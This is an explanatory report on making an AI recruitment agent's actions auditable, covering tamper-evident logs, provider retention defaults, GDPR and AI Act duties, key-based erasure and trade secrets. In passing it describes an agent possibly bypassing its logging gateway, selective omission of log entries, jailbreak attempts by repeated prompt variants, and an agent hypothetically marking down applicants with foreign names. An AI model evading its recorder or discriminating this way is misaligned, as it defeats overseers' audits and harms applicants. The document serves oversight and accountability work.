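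Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheaper network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain. At that rate, anchoring the recruitment agent's entries would cost about $1.15 a day, or $420 a year. Anchoring them directly on Ethereum would cost about $3,440 a day at the fees the team assumed. The team measured the computing work per transaction on a test network but assumed the fees, including a price of $2,500 for Ethereum's currency.

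If the agent works at a steady pace, a batch fills in just under three minutes. An intruder has roughly that long, plus the network delay, to change an entry before its batch is anchored. At a quiet time, a half-full batch might stay open for an hour, so the company should close each batch after 100 entries or three minutes, whichever comes first. This would at most roughly double the cost. A blockchain outage or an operator who deliberately delays anchoring would also leave more time for tampering, so someone outside the company should watch for missing anchors.

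The three-minute window matters mainly against intruders. A company usually has no reason to falsify its own log until the applicant complains, perhaps weeks after the rejection, so one timestamp a day would guard against that almost as well as 500 anchors. A small company that can't justify a blockchain could get most of the benefit by sending one hash to a timestamping service every evening and keeping the reply with the log.

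### An intact log can still be wrong

These methods protect entries only once they are in the log. If the recorder never received an action, or recorded something false, the hashes will preserve the mistake. A company that wanted to hide a rejection made without approval could configure its gateway to leave such cases out, and every hash, signature and anchor would still be valid.

Zhao and colleagues prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot establish that an agent obeyed a rule if the audited party chooses which entries to submit. Omitting a violation changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoint, so the resulting log passes the same checks as a complete log with no violations.

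In one experiment, the log that an agent's framework kept about itself contained 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the framework flagged all 28. NovaFabric's tests show a similar gap. The system rejected all three kinds of tampering and recorded every expected model call and tool call. But it captured only about 65% of the evidence the test scenarios called for, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event.

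This objection is correct, but it is a reason to improve the recorder, not to abandon tamper evidence. Without a hash chain, the outside log that caught all 28 changes would be just as easy to edit later. The more useful replies propose ways to make it harder for an action to go unrecorded, or for one party to control every copy of the log.

#### Recorders that can prove what they are running

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't alter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that phones use such areas to protect fingerprints and keys. Through remote attestation, the processor can also issue a signed report containing a hash of the loaded program, which is a short code computed from its contents. An outsider can compare this hash with that of a published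 version of the program without inspecting the machine.

If the tool gateway ran in such an area, the applicant's lawyer could check that the company hadn't secretly modified it to skip unapproved rejections. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work. The agent might still be able to bypass the gateway.

The lawyer would have to trust the chip maker instead of the company. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the chip's design, an up-to-date list of approved programs and the vendor's attestation system. An attested gateway can also receive false information. It could prove that the reply from the verification firm was "no match", but not that the firm had searched for the right name.

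*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a hardware-bound component that holds the agent's credentials and signs every call that needs one. The component logs each call it signs or refuses. It also sends the latest hash of its log with each call, so every service the agent contacts has evidence of what the log contained at that point. An administrator can still switch the component off, but doing so leaves a visible gap in its heartbeat, a signed signal it sends regularly. The component can't observe local actions that need no credential, such as editing a file, so it relies on the agent's own software to report them.

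*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) deals with lost entries through a system that allows an action only after safely storing its entry. In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, a log operator can promise to add an entry later, and auditors have to detect whether the operator failed to add it. The paper's design suits the rejection email, but it doesn't help when an agent acts without requesting permission.

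#### Copies that the company doesn't control

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that users, agents and services each produce their own records. It argues that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't give an outsider evidence that the agent's side is unable to deny. The design would combine attestation, which addresses whether a record is authentic, with transparency logs, which address whether it existed at the claimed time. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, like Sharif's, and doesn't solve the problem of services that refuse to record what happened or parties that collude.

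*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) goes further by having the receiving service sign a receipt for each call. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a transparency log. If the mail service did this, the company couldn't later claim that the agent had sent a different message, because the company doesn't have the mail service's signing key. Creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the delay of sending it to a real public log.

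Receipts also have gaps. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. The operator of the transparency log could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. The bigger problem for now is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The rejected applicant also couldn't read the receipts unless the company decrypted them.

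Schneier and Kelsey proposed a much older method that needs only two willing parties, in which machines regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs. The recruitment agent's gateway could include its latest hash in every licence request, and the verification firm could include its own in every reply. With 2,000 checks a day, each firm would log a new hash from the other about every 43 seconds on average, without paying blockchain fees. Neither could then rewrite its history undetected unless the other helped.

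## Deciding who keeps the records, for how long, and who may read them

Even a tamper-evident log is useless in a dispute if someone has already deleted it. Suppose the software firm runs the agent on its own servers and buys access to a language model from a separate provider. At least six organisations hold some record of the warehouse rejection, and each has its own deletion schedule.

| Holder | What it holds | How the company could get it |
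|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and replies, including the CV text and the score | Only through the software firm, which is the provider's customer |
| Software firm | The agent's steps, the gateway's records, the recruiter's approval | Website or export |
| Verification firm | The name it searched for and the register's reply | By asking, unless a contract gives it a right |
| The company | The application, the job requirements, its database logs, any exports | It already has them |
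| Mail service | What it sent, to whom and when | Through its own administrator account |
| Operator of the licence register | The search as it arrived | By asking, perhaps without success |

The company has no contract with the model provider, so it can't choose how long the provider keeps the prompts. It has more influence over the mail service, but the default period may be too short. If the company uses Exchange Online with premium auditing, Microsoft keeps the mail audit records for one year unless the customer sets a longer period, up to ten years. Under the default, some of the best evidence of what the agent sent will disappear three years before California's retention period ends. Microsoft keeps its optional logs of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which is at least a day short of the EU's six-month minimum because six calendar months last at least 181 days.

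### What "under their control" leaves unclear

The EU AI Act makes providers and deployers keep only the logs under their control. When the software firm hosts everything, there are at least three ways to read this:

- Control means possession. Only the software firm has a duty, and the company could avoid one by never exporting a log.
- Control means a right to obtain a copy. The company has a duty if its contract lets it export the logs.
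- Control means deciding when the logs disappear. The duty falls on whoever sets the retention period.

The possession reading is the least convincing, because it rewards a company for not looking at its own agent's log. The other two readings often lead to the same result. For example, Anthropic lets customers on its Enterprise plan set the retention period for chats, with a minimum of 30 days, and nobody can recover the data once that period ends. If a customer chose 30 days and its recruiters screened CVs in those chats, it could hardly argue that the logs were outside its control.

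No court has had reason to decide when a company controls a log, since the record-keeping duties don't start until December 2027. Until one does, a company should assume that it controls any log it can export.

### What the model providers keep by default

Model providers store customers' text mainly to detect misuse and to let customers continue a conversation or task later. Copies kept for these two purposes often have different retention periods. The defaults below are for business customers in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's guide to API data and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *API and data retention*. The cloud companies' defaults come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, AWS's *Data retention* and Microsoft's privacy page for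 its Foundry service.

| Service | Text kept to detect misuse | Text kept for agents and conversations | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to 30 days | 30 days in the Responses API; until the customer deletes it in the agents service | Needs approval; excludes the agents service |
| Anthropic | Up to 30 days for most models; at least 30 for Claude Fable and Mythos 5 and later | Until the customer deletes it in Managed Agents | Needs approval; excludes Managed Agents unless the customer hosts them |
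| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts up to 90 days for most Google models; everything up to 30 days for "Advanced AI" models from other companies | Stored by default in the Interactions API; seven days for the Deep Research agent | Customer must change several settings; not always available for "Advanced AI" |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model; up to 30 days for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Stored by default in the Responses API where the model's own policy applies | Customer sets the mode to "none"; models that require retention then stop working |
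| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of suspicious prompts and replies; no period stated | In the customer's own Azure account until the customer deletes it | Approved customers can stop storage for human review |

The software firm or the company still has to save every prompt and reply itself, because it can't rely on the provider's copy. An applicant may complain months after the rejection, when a 30-day copy has been deleted. The customer may be unable to get the copy even before then. AWS warns that after a customer turns storage off, some models' text may still be stored for safety review in a form the customer can't retrieve.

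"Zero retention" also has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which are programs that look for misuse, and if a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years. A CV that triggers a classifier could stay with Anthropic long after the company has deleted its own copy. Anthropic also treats the use of a feature that stores data as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data, and the customer sees no error. Amazon Bedrock is stricter and blocks a model that needs retention, but its setting applies to one cloud region at a time, so an engineer who moves the agent to another region has to set it again.

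The documentation is sometimes inconsistent. One Anthropic page gives a 30-day retention limit for ordinary API calls, but according to another, prompts and outputs are not retained by default except for the Fable and Mythos models. Google Cloud requires customers using Claude Fable 5 on its platform to enable sharing of the retained text with Anthropic, but according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, that text stays in Google's cloud. It is safest for the company not to rely on a provider's copy for evidence, but to assume one exists when telling applicants where their data goes.

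#### Storage and monitoring in separate hands

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. It argued that some attacks, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six such models, the newest added on 9 November.

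Many regulated businesses objected to letting an outside firm hold their text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on a rival approach that OpenAI was testing with early customers. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the text stays in storage the customer controls, or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems examine the text and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. Anthropic followed in September with a similar plan, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The text is stored in the customer's own cloud account, Anthropic monitors it with automated systems, and alerts go to the customer's staff. The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

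These systems are meant to catch misuse, and a rolling window of recent text is not an audit trail. Still, they show that one organisation can store records while another examines them. But a customer who controls the storage can presumably also delete records, which is a problem if the customer is the one misbehaving.

### Who should hold the main copy

| Custodian | Conflict of interest | Cost to the company | Security | If a company fails |
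|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | High: the applicant is accusing it | Storage and staff | Depends on its own competence | Survives the software firm's failure |
| The software firm | High: it may want to hide a fault in its agent, or please its customer | Low, usually part of the price | Often better staffed, but one break-in can expose many customers | Lost if the firm closes or the contract ends badly |
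| Both | Lower: each copy can expose changes to the other | Two stores, and the work of comparing them | Two places to steal from, but no single point of loss | Survives either failure |
| An independent third party | Lowest, though whoever pays can replace it | Highest | One more organisation holding applicants' data | Survives both failures, but not its own |

Duplicate copies are probably the best choice for the recruitment agent. The software firm keeps the original, and the company receives a full export every day. If the two differ, an investigator at least knows which entries to check. The copies are weaker evidence when both firms would benefit from altering the records in the same way, for example if the agent had marked down applicants with foreign names.

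An independent custodian would help with that, but it would have to receive 2,000 people's CVs a day. Giving it only a daily hash of the records avoids sharing the CVs, but a hash can't replace a lost record. A full independent copy therefore makes sense mainly where neither party is likely to outlast the retention period, or where nobody would trust either of them.

### Setting the periods

AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. Separate periods are sensible, but these categories depend on who uses a record. AWS puts incident investigation under operational logs, so the licence search could vanish after 90 days, before the applicant complains. It is better to sort records by what they reveal about a decision, and then:

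1. List every duty to keep records and every deadline for bringing a claim, in each place where the company hires.
2. For each type of record, take the longest duty as the minimum.
3. Add time only for a stated reason, such as a claim that could still arrive, because data protection law limits how long the company may keep personal data.
4. Choose the event that starts the clock.
5. Make the deletion program check for legal holds before it deletes anything.
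6. Delete on the due date, including from exports and backups, and record the deletion.

When a retention period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose the agent scores a CV in March and the company rejects the applicant in July. If each record's period starts when the record is created, the score will be deleted four months before the record of the rejection it helps explain. Starting both periods at the rejection avoids this. The period for the agent's instructions and settings needs to start later, because they help explain every decision made with them. If the company uses version 4.2.1 until 30 June 2028, it must keep that version's settings as long as the records of that day's applicants.

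#### The recruitment agent in Germany and California

The AI Act requires the company to keep logs about an applicant in Germany for at least six months. A rejected applicant there generally has two months to make a written claim for discrimination compensation, and then three months to sue. Six months covers both deadlines, but a claim filed on the last day takes time to reach the company. Keeping the logs for eight months from the decision would be defensible. Other EU countries have different deadlines, so the company would have to set a period for each.

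California's employment rules require companies to keep records for four years. Applicants generally have three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and one more year to sue after it issues a right-to-sue notice, so they could sue after the four years end. By then the company would normally know about the complaint and have a legal hold in place.

| Record | Clock starts | Germany | California |
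|---|---|---|---|
| Entries and payloads about an applicant | Decision on the application | 8 months | 4 years |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Last decision made with them | 8 months | 4 years |
| Technical data with no bearing on a decision | Creation | 14 days | 14 days, if a lawyer agrees that the rules don't cover it |
| Log of who read the records | Deletion of the record concerned | 1 year | 1 year |

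The last two rows are judgments, since no rule sets those periods. Under this schedule, if the company rejected an applicant on 10 March 2028, it would delete the record on 10 November 2028 in Germany and on 10 March 2032 in California. It should store the German and Californian records separately. AWS recommends unalterable storage for compliance logs, but if the company locked all the records for four years, it couldn't delete the German ones on time.

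#### Holds and deletions

A legal hold for one applicant should cover that application's entries and payloads, and the settings in use at the time. It also has to apply to the software firm and the verification firm, since either might otherwise delete its share of the records on schedule. Stopping all deletion would be simpler but would keep thousands of unrelated CVs because of one complaint. If the complaint alleges that the agent discriminates against a whole group, the hold has to be much wider, and a court can order the company to preserve more.

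Scheduled deletion can look like tampering, because removing an entry breaks a hash chain. The company can keep the deleted entry's hash, so that later entries can still be verified, and record the rule that required the deletion. AESIA recommends that someone authorise and document every deletion. In its example, one person sets the retention periods and another deletes the records, which makes it harder for one person alone to shorten a period and destroy an awkward record.

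### How much storage this takes

At 512 bytes each, a day's log entries take up 25.6 MB, so even four years of them are small:

25.6 MB × 1,461 days = about 37 GB over four years

If each payload averages 20 KB, or roughly 3,000 words of plain text, the payloads take up far more:

50,000 payloads × 20 KB = 1 GB a day

1 GB × 1,461 days = about 1.5 TB over four years

At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte a month, the full four-year store would cost about $30 a month, and a second copy would cost another $30. If every applicant were in Germany, the eight-month schedule would need only about 250 GB.

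The payload size is the weakest assumption. If the agent proposes 1,000 rejections a day and the company saves a 1 MB screenshot of the recruiter's screen for each, the screenshots alone will add 1 GB a day. The company can save space by storing repeated text once, such as job requirements that may appear in thousands of prompts, and referring to it by its hash. Either way, storage is cheap compared with the staff time needed to protect and search 1.5 TB of applicants' data.

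### Who may read the records

| Reader | What they may read | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who operate the agent | Technical fields; payloads only for the case they are repairing | Temporary permission linked to a fault report |
| Recruiters who use it | Applications for their own vacancies | While the vacancy is open |
| Auditors | All entries, and a sample of payloads | Read-only copy, for the length of the audit |
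| Regulators | What their request covers | A lawyer checks the request and records what the company sent |
| Applicants | Entries about themselves, without other people's data | After an identity check |
| Storage administrators | No content | Deletion needs a second person's approval |

Model providers' rules for their own staff are a useful example to follow. At Microsoft, employees who review suspected misuse must have a manager approve temporary access, and they then look up individual requests by identifier from secured computers. Under similar rules, an engineer repairing the recruitment agent could open application 20417 but not browse the other 1,999 from that day.

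The company also needs a log of who read the log. AESIA suggests recording the reader's identity, permission level and location, and the date and time. The company should add the application number and the reason, because "opened by R-07 at 16:20" doesn't show whether the recruiter was reviewing a complaint or looking up a former partner. Anthropic records every human access to its retained text in a log that the reviewers can't suppress or alter. Similarly, the people covered by the recruitment agent's access log shouldn't administer it. Someone also has to read the log regularly or set an alarm for unusual patterns, such as one account opening 500 cases in an evening.

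AESIA also suggests making separate copies for readers, so that their work can't damage the main store. Those copies need the same access rules and deletion dates as the original.

### What to put in the contract

The company should settle these points with the software firm before the agent handles its first application:

- Export: the firm delivers all entries, payloads and hashes every day, in a documented format that other software can read.
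- Retention: the firm keeps its own copy for the periods in the company's schedule, and then deletes it.
- Notice before deletion: outside that schedule, the firm gives 30 days' notice and waits until the company confirms that it has a complete copy.
- Legal holds: the firm suspends deletion within one working day of a request.
- Investigations: the firm names a contact, answers within a fixed number of days and provides an engineer who can explain the entries.
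- Access: the firm tells the company which of its staff opened the company's records, and why.
- Suppliers: the verification firm and any other subcontractor accept the same terms on retention, holds and investigations.
- Changes: the firm passes on any change to the model provider's retention rules.
- End of contract: the firm delivers a final export before it deletes anything.

The easily forgotten clause on changes lets OpenAI withdraw zero retention on particular models from a particular customer after written notice. That notice would go to the software firm, and the hiring company might keep telling applicants that nobody else stores their data.

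Large model providers are unlikely to accept a small customer's terms on holds or investigations, so the software firm should save the prompts and replies itself. The company can also ask to see the agent's technical documentation before it signs. The ISO/IEC draft would require that documentation to include the provider's data retention policies.

Daily exports protect the company better than a contract, which is of little use once the software firm has gone bankrupt and switched off its servers. To check that the exports work, someone at the company should pick an old application number at random every few months and try to reconstruct the decision from the company's own copy, without the software firm's help.

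## Protecting personal data and trade secrets in the records

A full record of the warehouse rejection would help the rejected applicant most, because the applicant may never be able to prove the mistake without the exact name that the second agent searched for. But the company can't know in advance who will complain, so it has to keep the same record for everyone. If all its applicants were in Germany, keeping records for eight months would mean holding about 490,000 applications at any time. Nearly all the applicants would bear the risk of a leak without ever needing the record. The log would also show how each recruiter works and contain instructions that the software firm regards as its property.

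### Full capture or minimal capture

Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action of an agent to a person and contest it afterwards, which requires a detailed record. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that detailed logs can also help protect privacy by showing which personal data the agent used at each step, whether any of it was especially sensitive, and whether an employee abused the system.

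The same guide also gives many of the reasons for minimal capture. Logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance", the people who manage the logs may breach confidentiality, and a company may reuse the logged text for other purposes, such as adjusting a language model. The AEPD is particularly concerned about components that serve several purposes. If a company uses one language model for hiring, payroll and sick leave, that model's log could combine a person's application, salary and illnesses. The AEPD recommends that such a component record only the origin and type of each request, and that the content be logged separately for each purpose.

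For the recruitment agent, it makes sense to keep the full content of the steps that can end an application: the CV as the agent read it, the licence search, the score, the approval and the email. Most other steps need only a bare entry. Since the payload store holds the full content, the log entries can follow the AEPD's advice to log only essential information, replace names with codes and set expiry dates.

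### What the GDPR requires

Nearly all of the recruitment agent's log is personal data under the GDPR, because application number 20417 can be traced to a person. The company is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the software firm is its processor, which follows the company's instructions. If the software firm uses the logs to train its own products, it becomes a controller too and needs its own legal basis.

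Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis. Consent is a poor basis for logging, since an applicant can hardly refuse freely, and the company would have to delete or anonymise the data if the applicant withdrew consent. From December 2027, the company can rely on its legal obligation to keep the logs that the AI Act requires. Until then, and for anything beyond those logs, it will mostly have to rely on a legitimate interest, such as investigating faults, and weigh that interest against the applicants' interests. CVs that reveal someone's health, religion or union membership need a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR.

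Minimisation means the company may keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose, and storage limitation means it must delete or anonymise the data once that purpose has ended. Neither rule sets a number of days. In 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, recommended a general retention period of six months to a year for logs of who used personal data. That advice is about tracing users, so it's only a rough guide to how long a company should keep a rejected applicant's CV.

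An applicant can ask for a copy of their data, and the company normally has one month to answer, so it needs to be able to find all 25 entries by application number and remove other people's data from them. The company must also respect recruiters' rights when it handles these records. In a 2023 case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can find out when and why someone consulted their data, but generally not which employee did so, unless they need the name to exercise their rights. In Germany, a works council also has a say over technology that can monitor employees, which probably includes a log of how long each recruiter spent on each case.

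The right to erasure does not apply if a law requires the company to keep the data or if the company needs the data for a legal claim. Under Article 18, an applicant who is preparing a lawsuit can also require the company to keep data that the applicant needs but the company no longer does.

#### Does the six-month minimum settle the matter?

Once the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies, the company will have grounds to refuse an applicant who demands erasure in the third month, but the rule leaves several questions open.

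The retention rule sets a minimum time for keeping the logs but doesn't specify what they must contain, so it doesn't justify keeping a CV photograph that nobody needs to monitor the agent. It also sets no maximum, so the company has to justify the last two months of its German retention schedule by the claims that people could still bring.

The six-month minimum also does not apply where other law provides otherwise, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The GDPR's right to erasure, in turn, does not apply where there is a legal duty to keep the data, so read literally, each law defers to the other. The most sensible reading is that the GDPR sets no shorter period for logs, so the six months apply to whatever the AI Act requires the company to log. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities,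 are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported in mid-2026 that they might adopt the final version by the end of the year, but apparently no draft had appeared by early December.

| Data about an applicant in Germany | Likely lawful basis | If the applicant asks for erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the AI Act requires, months 1 to 6 | Legal obligation, from December 2027 | The company can refuse |
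| The same entries, months 7 and 8 | Legitimate interest in defending itself | It can refuse while it needs them for a possible claim |
| Full text from a failed file conversion | Legitimate interest in repairing the fault | It should delete the text once the fault is fixed |
| CVs reused to train the agent | Needs a separate justification | Refusing would be difficult |

### Protecting the applicant's entry

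| Technique | What it would do to the record of the rejection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping fields | The agent scores a CV without a name, photograph or address | Nobody can recover what the company never kept |
| Replacing names with codes | "Application 20417" and "R-12" stand for people | Anyone with the list of codes can reverse it |
| Separating payload from entry | The CV is in another store, and the entry holds its hash | The entry can still reveal that someone applied and was rejected |
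| A key for each entry | Opening the licence search doesn't open the CV | The company must protect many keys |
| Disclosing selected entries | The applicant's lawyer can read three payloads out of thousands | The company could try to withhold the most awkward one |
| Destroying keys | The payloads become unreadable, even in old backups | It fails if a copy of the key survives |

Dropping fields works best step by step. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers emails: it doesn't need the recipient's name to check the grammar, and it doesn't need to analyse the text to send the message. Similarly, the recruitment agent needs the applicant's name for the licence search but not for the score. Removing the name before scoring would also improve the log as evidence, because the company could show that the model never saw it. (A school or a previous employer might still suggest where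 the applicant comes from.)

Codes reduce the harm from a leak, but they don't take the log outside the GDPR, because the company can still look up who the applicant is. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. That could help an outside auditor but not the company.

A pending proposal to amend the GDPR, separate from the AI amendments that became law in July, is unlikely to change this soon. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

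#### Guessing a hashed email address

Some companies replace an email address with its hash and treat the result as anonymous. But an attacker can simply hash likely addresses until one matches. Suppose the attacker tries every combination of common names, formats and mail services:

10,000 first names × 100,000 surnames × 10 formats × 20 mail services = 200 billion addresses

Hashing an address in the log doesn't reliably hide it, because anyone with the log can hash a guess and check for a match. A high-end graphics card can compute roughly 20 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, so it could test about 200 billion possible addresses in ten seconds. A colleague who wants to know whether a particular person applied has to test only that person's address. An investigator can use a hash to confirm a suspected misspelling in the licence search, but anyone else with the log can use the same method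 to confirm a suspected applicant.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), in the final version adopted on 7 July, warn that plain hashes generally don't protect personal data well enough on a public blockchain. The two alternatives they describe are keyed hashes, which mix a secret key into the calculation, and salted hashes, which mix in a long random value, the salt. An attacker would then also have to guess the key or salt, which isn't feasible if it is long and random. The company has to keep it secret, because a salt stored next to the hash wouldn't stop anyone from guessing a particular person's address.

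If the company uses the same key for every entry, a given address always produces the same code. This makes it easy to find someone's earlier applications, but also to profile that person. A new salt for each entry prevents both. The EDPB considers even a keyed or salted hash to be personal data, although nobody should be able to link it to the original once the company has destroyed the key or salt.

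#### A key for each entry

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each payload with its own key, so that an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. The company doesn't have to store all these keys, because the system can calculate them from one master secret:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

entry key = HKDF(batch key, entry number)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. The same inputs always give the same key, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from an entry key to the batch key.

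The applicant's lawyer might receive the keys for the licence search, the score and the approval. The lawyer can then decrypt those payloads and check them against the hashes in the log entries, without seeing any other applicant's CV. Each entry leaves the time and the tool's name unencrypted, so a lawyer who receives all 25 entries can see which payloads are still encrypted and ask for more keys.

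Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the audit is cooperative. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can calculate the key to every entry in the batch. With 100 entries per batch and 25 per application, that would expose entries about at least three other applicants, and many more if the agent works on several applications at once.

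#### Erasure by destroying keys

If the company destroys the only key to a payload, the encrypted text remains but nobody can read it. This is useful for backups and locked storage, where deleting one person's file may be difficult or impossible.

In the Flight Recorder, however, deleting an entry's key achieves nothing while the batch key exists, because anyone with the batch key can recalculate the entry's key. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require the company to destroy or replace the batch key. But the master secret can regenerate the batch key, so to erase one applicant, the company would have to get rid of the master secret too and separately save the keys to everything it wanted to keep.

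The difficulty is that the batches are organised by time, while erasure requests concern individual people. It would be simpler to create a random key for each application and derive the 25 entry keys from it. The company could then erase one applicant's data by destroying one key, and a court order for that key would not expose anyone else's application. Storing 2,000 new 32-byte keys a day would take only 64 kilobytes. The company would have to make sure that no copy of a destroyed key survived in a backup, including at the software firm.

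Even then, the log entry contains the hash of the payload. If the payload is short and predictable, such as a licence search for a name, someone could guess it just as they could an email address. The company should therefore add a random value to each payload before hashing it, and store that value only inside the encrypted payload.

It is uncertain whether destroying the key counts as erasure under the GDPR. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they note that the answer depends partly on whether the remaining data can still be traced to a person. The EDPB accepts that destroying the key makes the text unintelligible, but only if nobody has copied the key and only until someone breaks the encryption. It also says that encrypted personal data are still personal data. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) may clarify what can remain, but they are still a consultation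 draft. The company should also delete the encrypted text where it can. Destroying the key is better used as a second safeguard than as a reason to keep German applicants' encrypted CVs for four years.

The EDPB is stricter about blockchains. It advises against putting personal data on one, even in encrypted or hashed form, and says a company isn't excused from complying because deletion is technically impossible. It also doesn't accept that the data can automatically be kept for as long as the blockchain exists. The Flight Recorder publishes only one 32-byte hash per batch, which should identify nobody once the payloads and their random values have been deleted. Still, the EDPB recommends considering other tools unless the strong integrity of a blockchain is necessary, which is another reason for the company to choose a timestamping service.

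### Trade secrets in the log

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is secret and commercially valuable for that reason, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Letting every engineer read a log could therefore weaken the legal protection of any trade secrets in it.

| Secret | Whose it usually is | Who might need it | How to limit what others see |
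|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the standing instructions to the model | Software firm | An auditor checking whether the agent favours certain schools | Record the version and hash in the log, and lodge the text with a third party |
| Scoring criteria | Company or software firm | A rejected applicant | Explain the criteria that affected this applicant |
| Customers' documents | Each customer | The customer, in its own disputes | Separate logs and keys for each customer |
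| Model's written reasoning | Model provider, by its own account | The company | Release it for specific incidents |

The software firm may refuse to include its system prompt in the company's daily export. It could instead deposit each version with a third party, which would release it if a court or regulator asked or if the software firm went bankrupt. This protects both sides reasonably well.

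Secrets can also leak without anyone opening the log. The AEPD warns that partial answers, metadata and even response times can reveal how a system works. It suggests limiting explanations of the system's reasoning and rules, and watching for people who try to piece them together from many questions. It also recommends keeping the intermediate data from each decision so that the company can repeat the decision. A company can follow both recommendations by recording the details but controlling who receives them.

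A trade secret doesn't automatically override an applicant's right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, though not necessarily to the algorithm. A business that believes this information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

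That right applies to automated decisions, so the company might object that a recruiter approved the rejection. The objection is weak if the recruiter just followed the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business receiving the score relies heavily on it. The warehouse applicant should therefore be able to learn that the agent found no licence and how much this mattered, without seeing the entire system prompt.

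### Reasoning that providers withhold

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, because a rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning and cheaply copy some of its ability. OpenAI also wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so it did not want to train the model to make its reasoning presentable. This meant that the full text might be unsuitable for users.

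Some providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have returned the model's full reasoning in encrypted form. The deployer's software stores the encrypted text and sends it back at the next step, so the model can continue even if the provider keeps nothing. This works well technically, but the deployer can't read the record it holds.

The company therefore can't check whether the agent considered asking for a copy of the licence. A summary is a weaker substitute because it may leave out the important sentence. If the encrypted text discusses the applicant, it is probably still personal data under the GDPR, but the company can't give the applicant a readable copy or check the text for errors.

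Even full access to the text wouldn't reliably show why the model acted. The company should still save the encrypted text along with the model version, and ask the software firm to negotiate a way for the provider to decrypt it after a serious incident. The provider would have to keep the key for as long as the company keeps the record, and it may not agree to that.

The company can get more useful evidence by changing how the agent scores applicants. Suppose the model has to fill in a score sheet, and an ordinary program adds up the points:

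licence 0 of 30 + experience 26 of 40 + other requirements 15 of 30 = 41 of 100

With a confirmed licence, the same applicant would have scored 71 and passed the threshold of 60. The sheet, which no provider can withhold, shows that the failed licence check was decisive. It doesn't show why the model gave 26 points for experience, so the company would still need to test the agent for bias.

### What the AI Act's confidentiality rule offers

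A software firm's logs may contain secrets that it doesn't want competitors to see. Article 78 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. They may request only data strictly necessary for assessing the risk or using their powers, and they must store the data securely and delete them once they no longer need them. They can still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings.

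This gives the software firm a good argument for narrowing a request. If an authority is investigating failed licence checks, the firm could offer the relevant entries and payloads instead of eight months of complete logs, and replace other applicants' names with codes. It could also mark which passages are secret and explain why. But Article 78 doesn't entitle the firm to refuse a justified request just because the log contains a trade secret.

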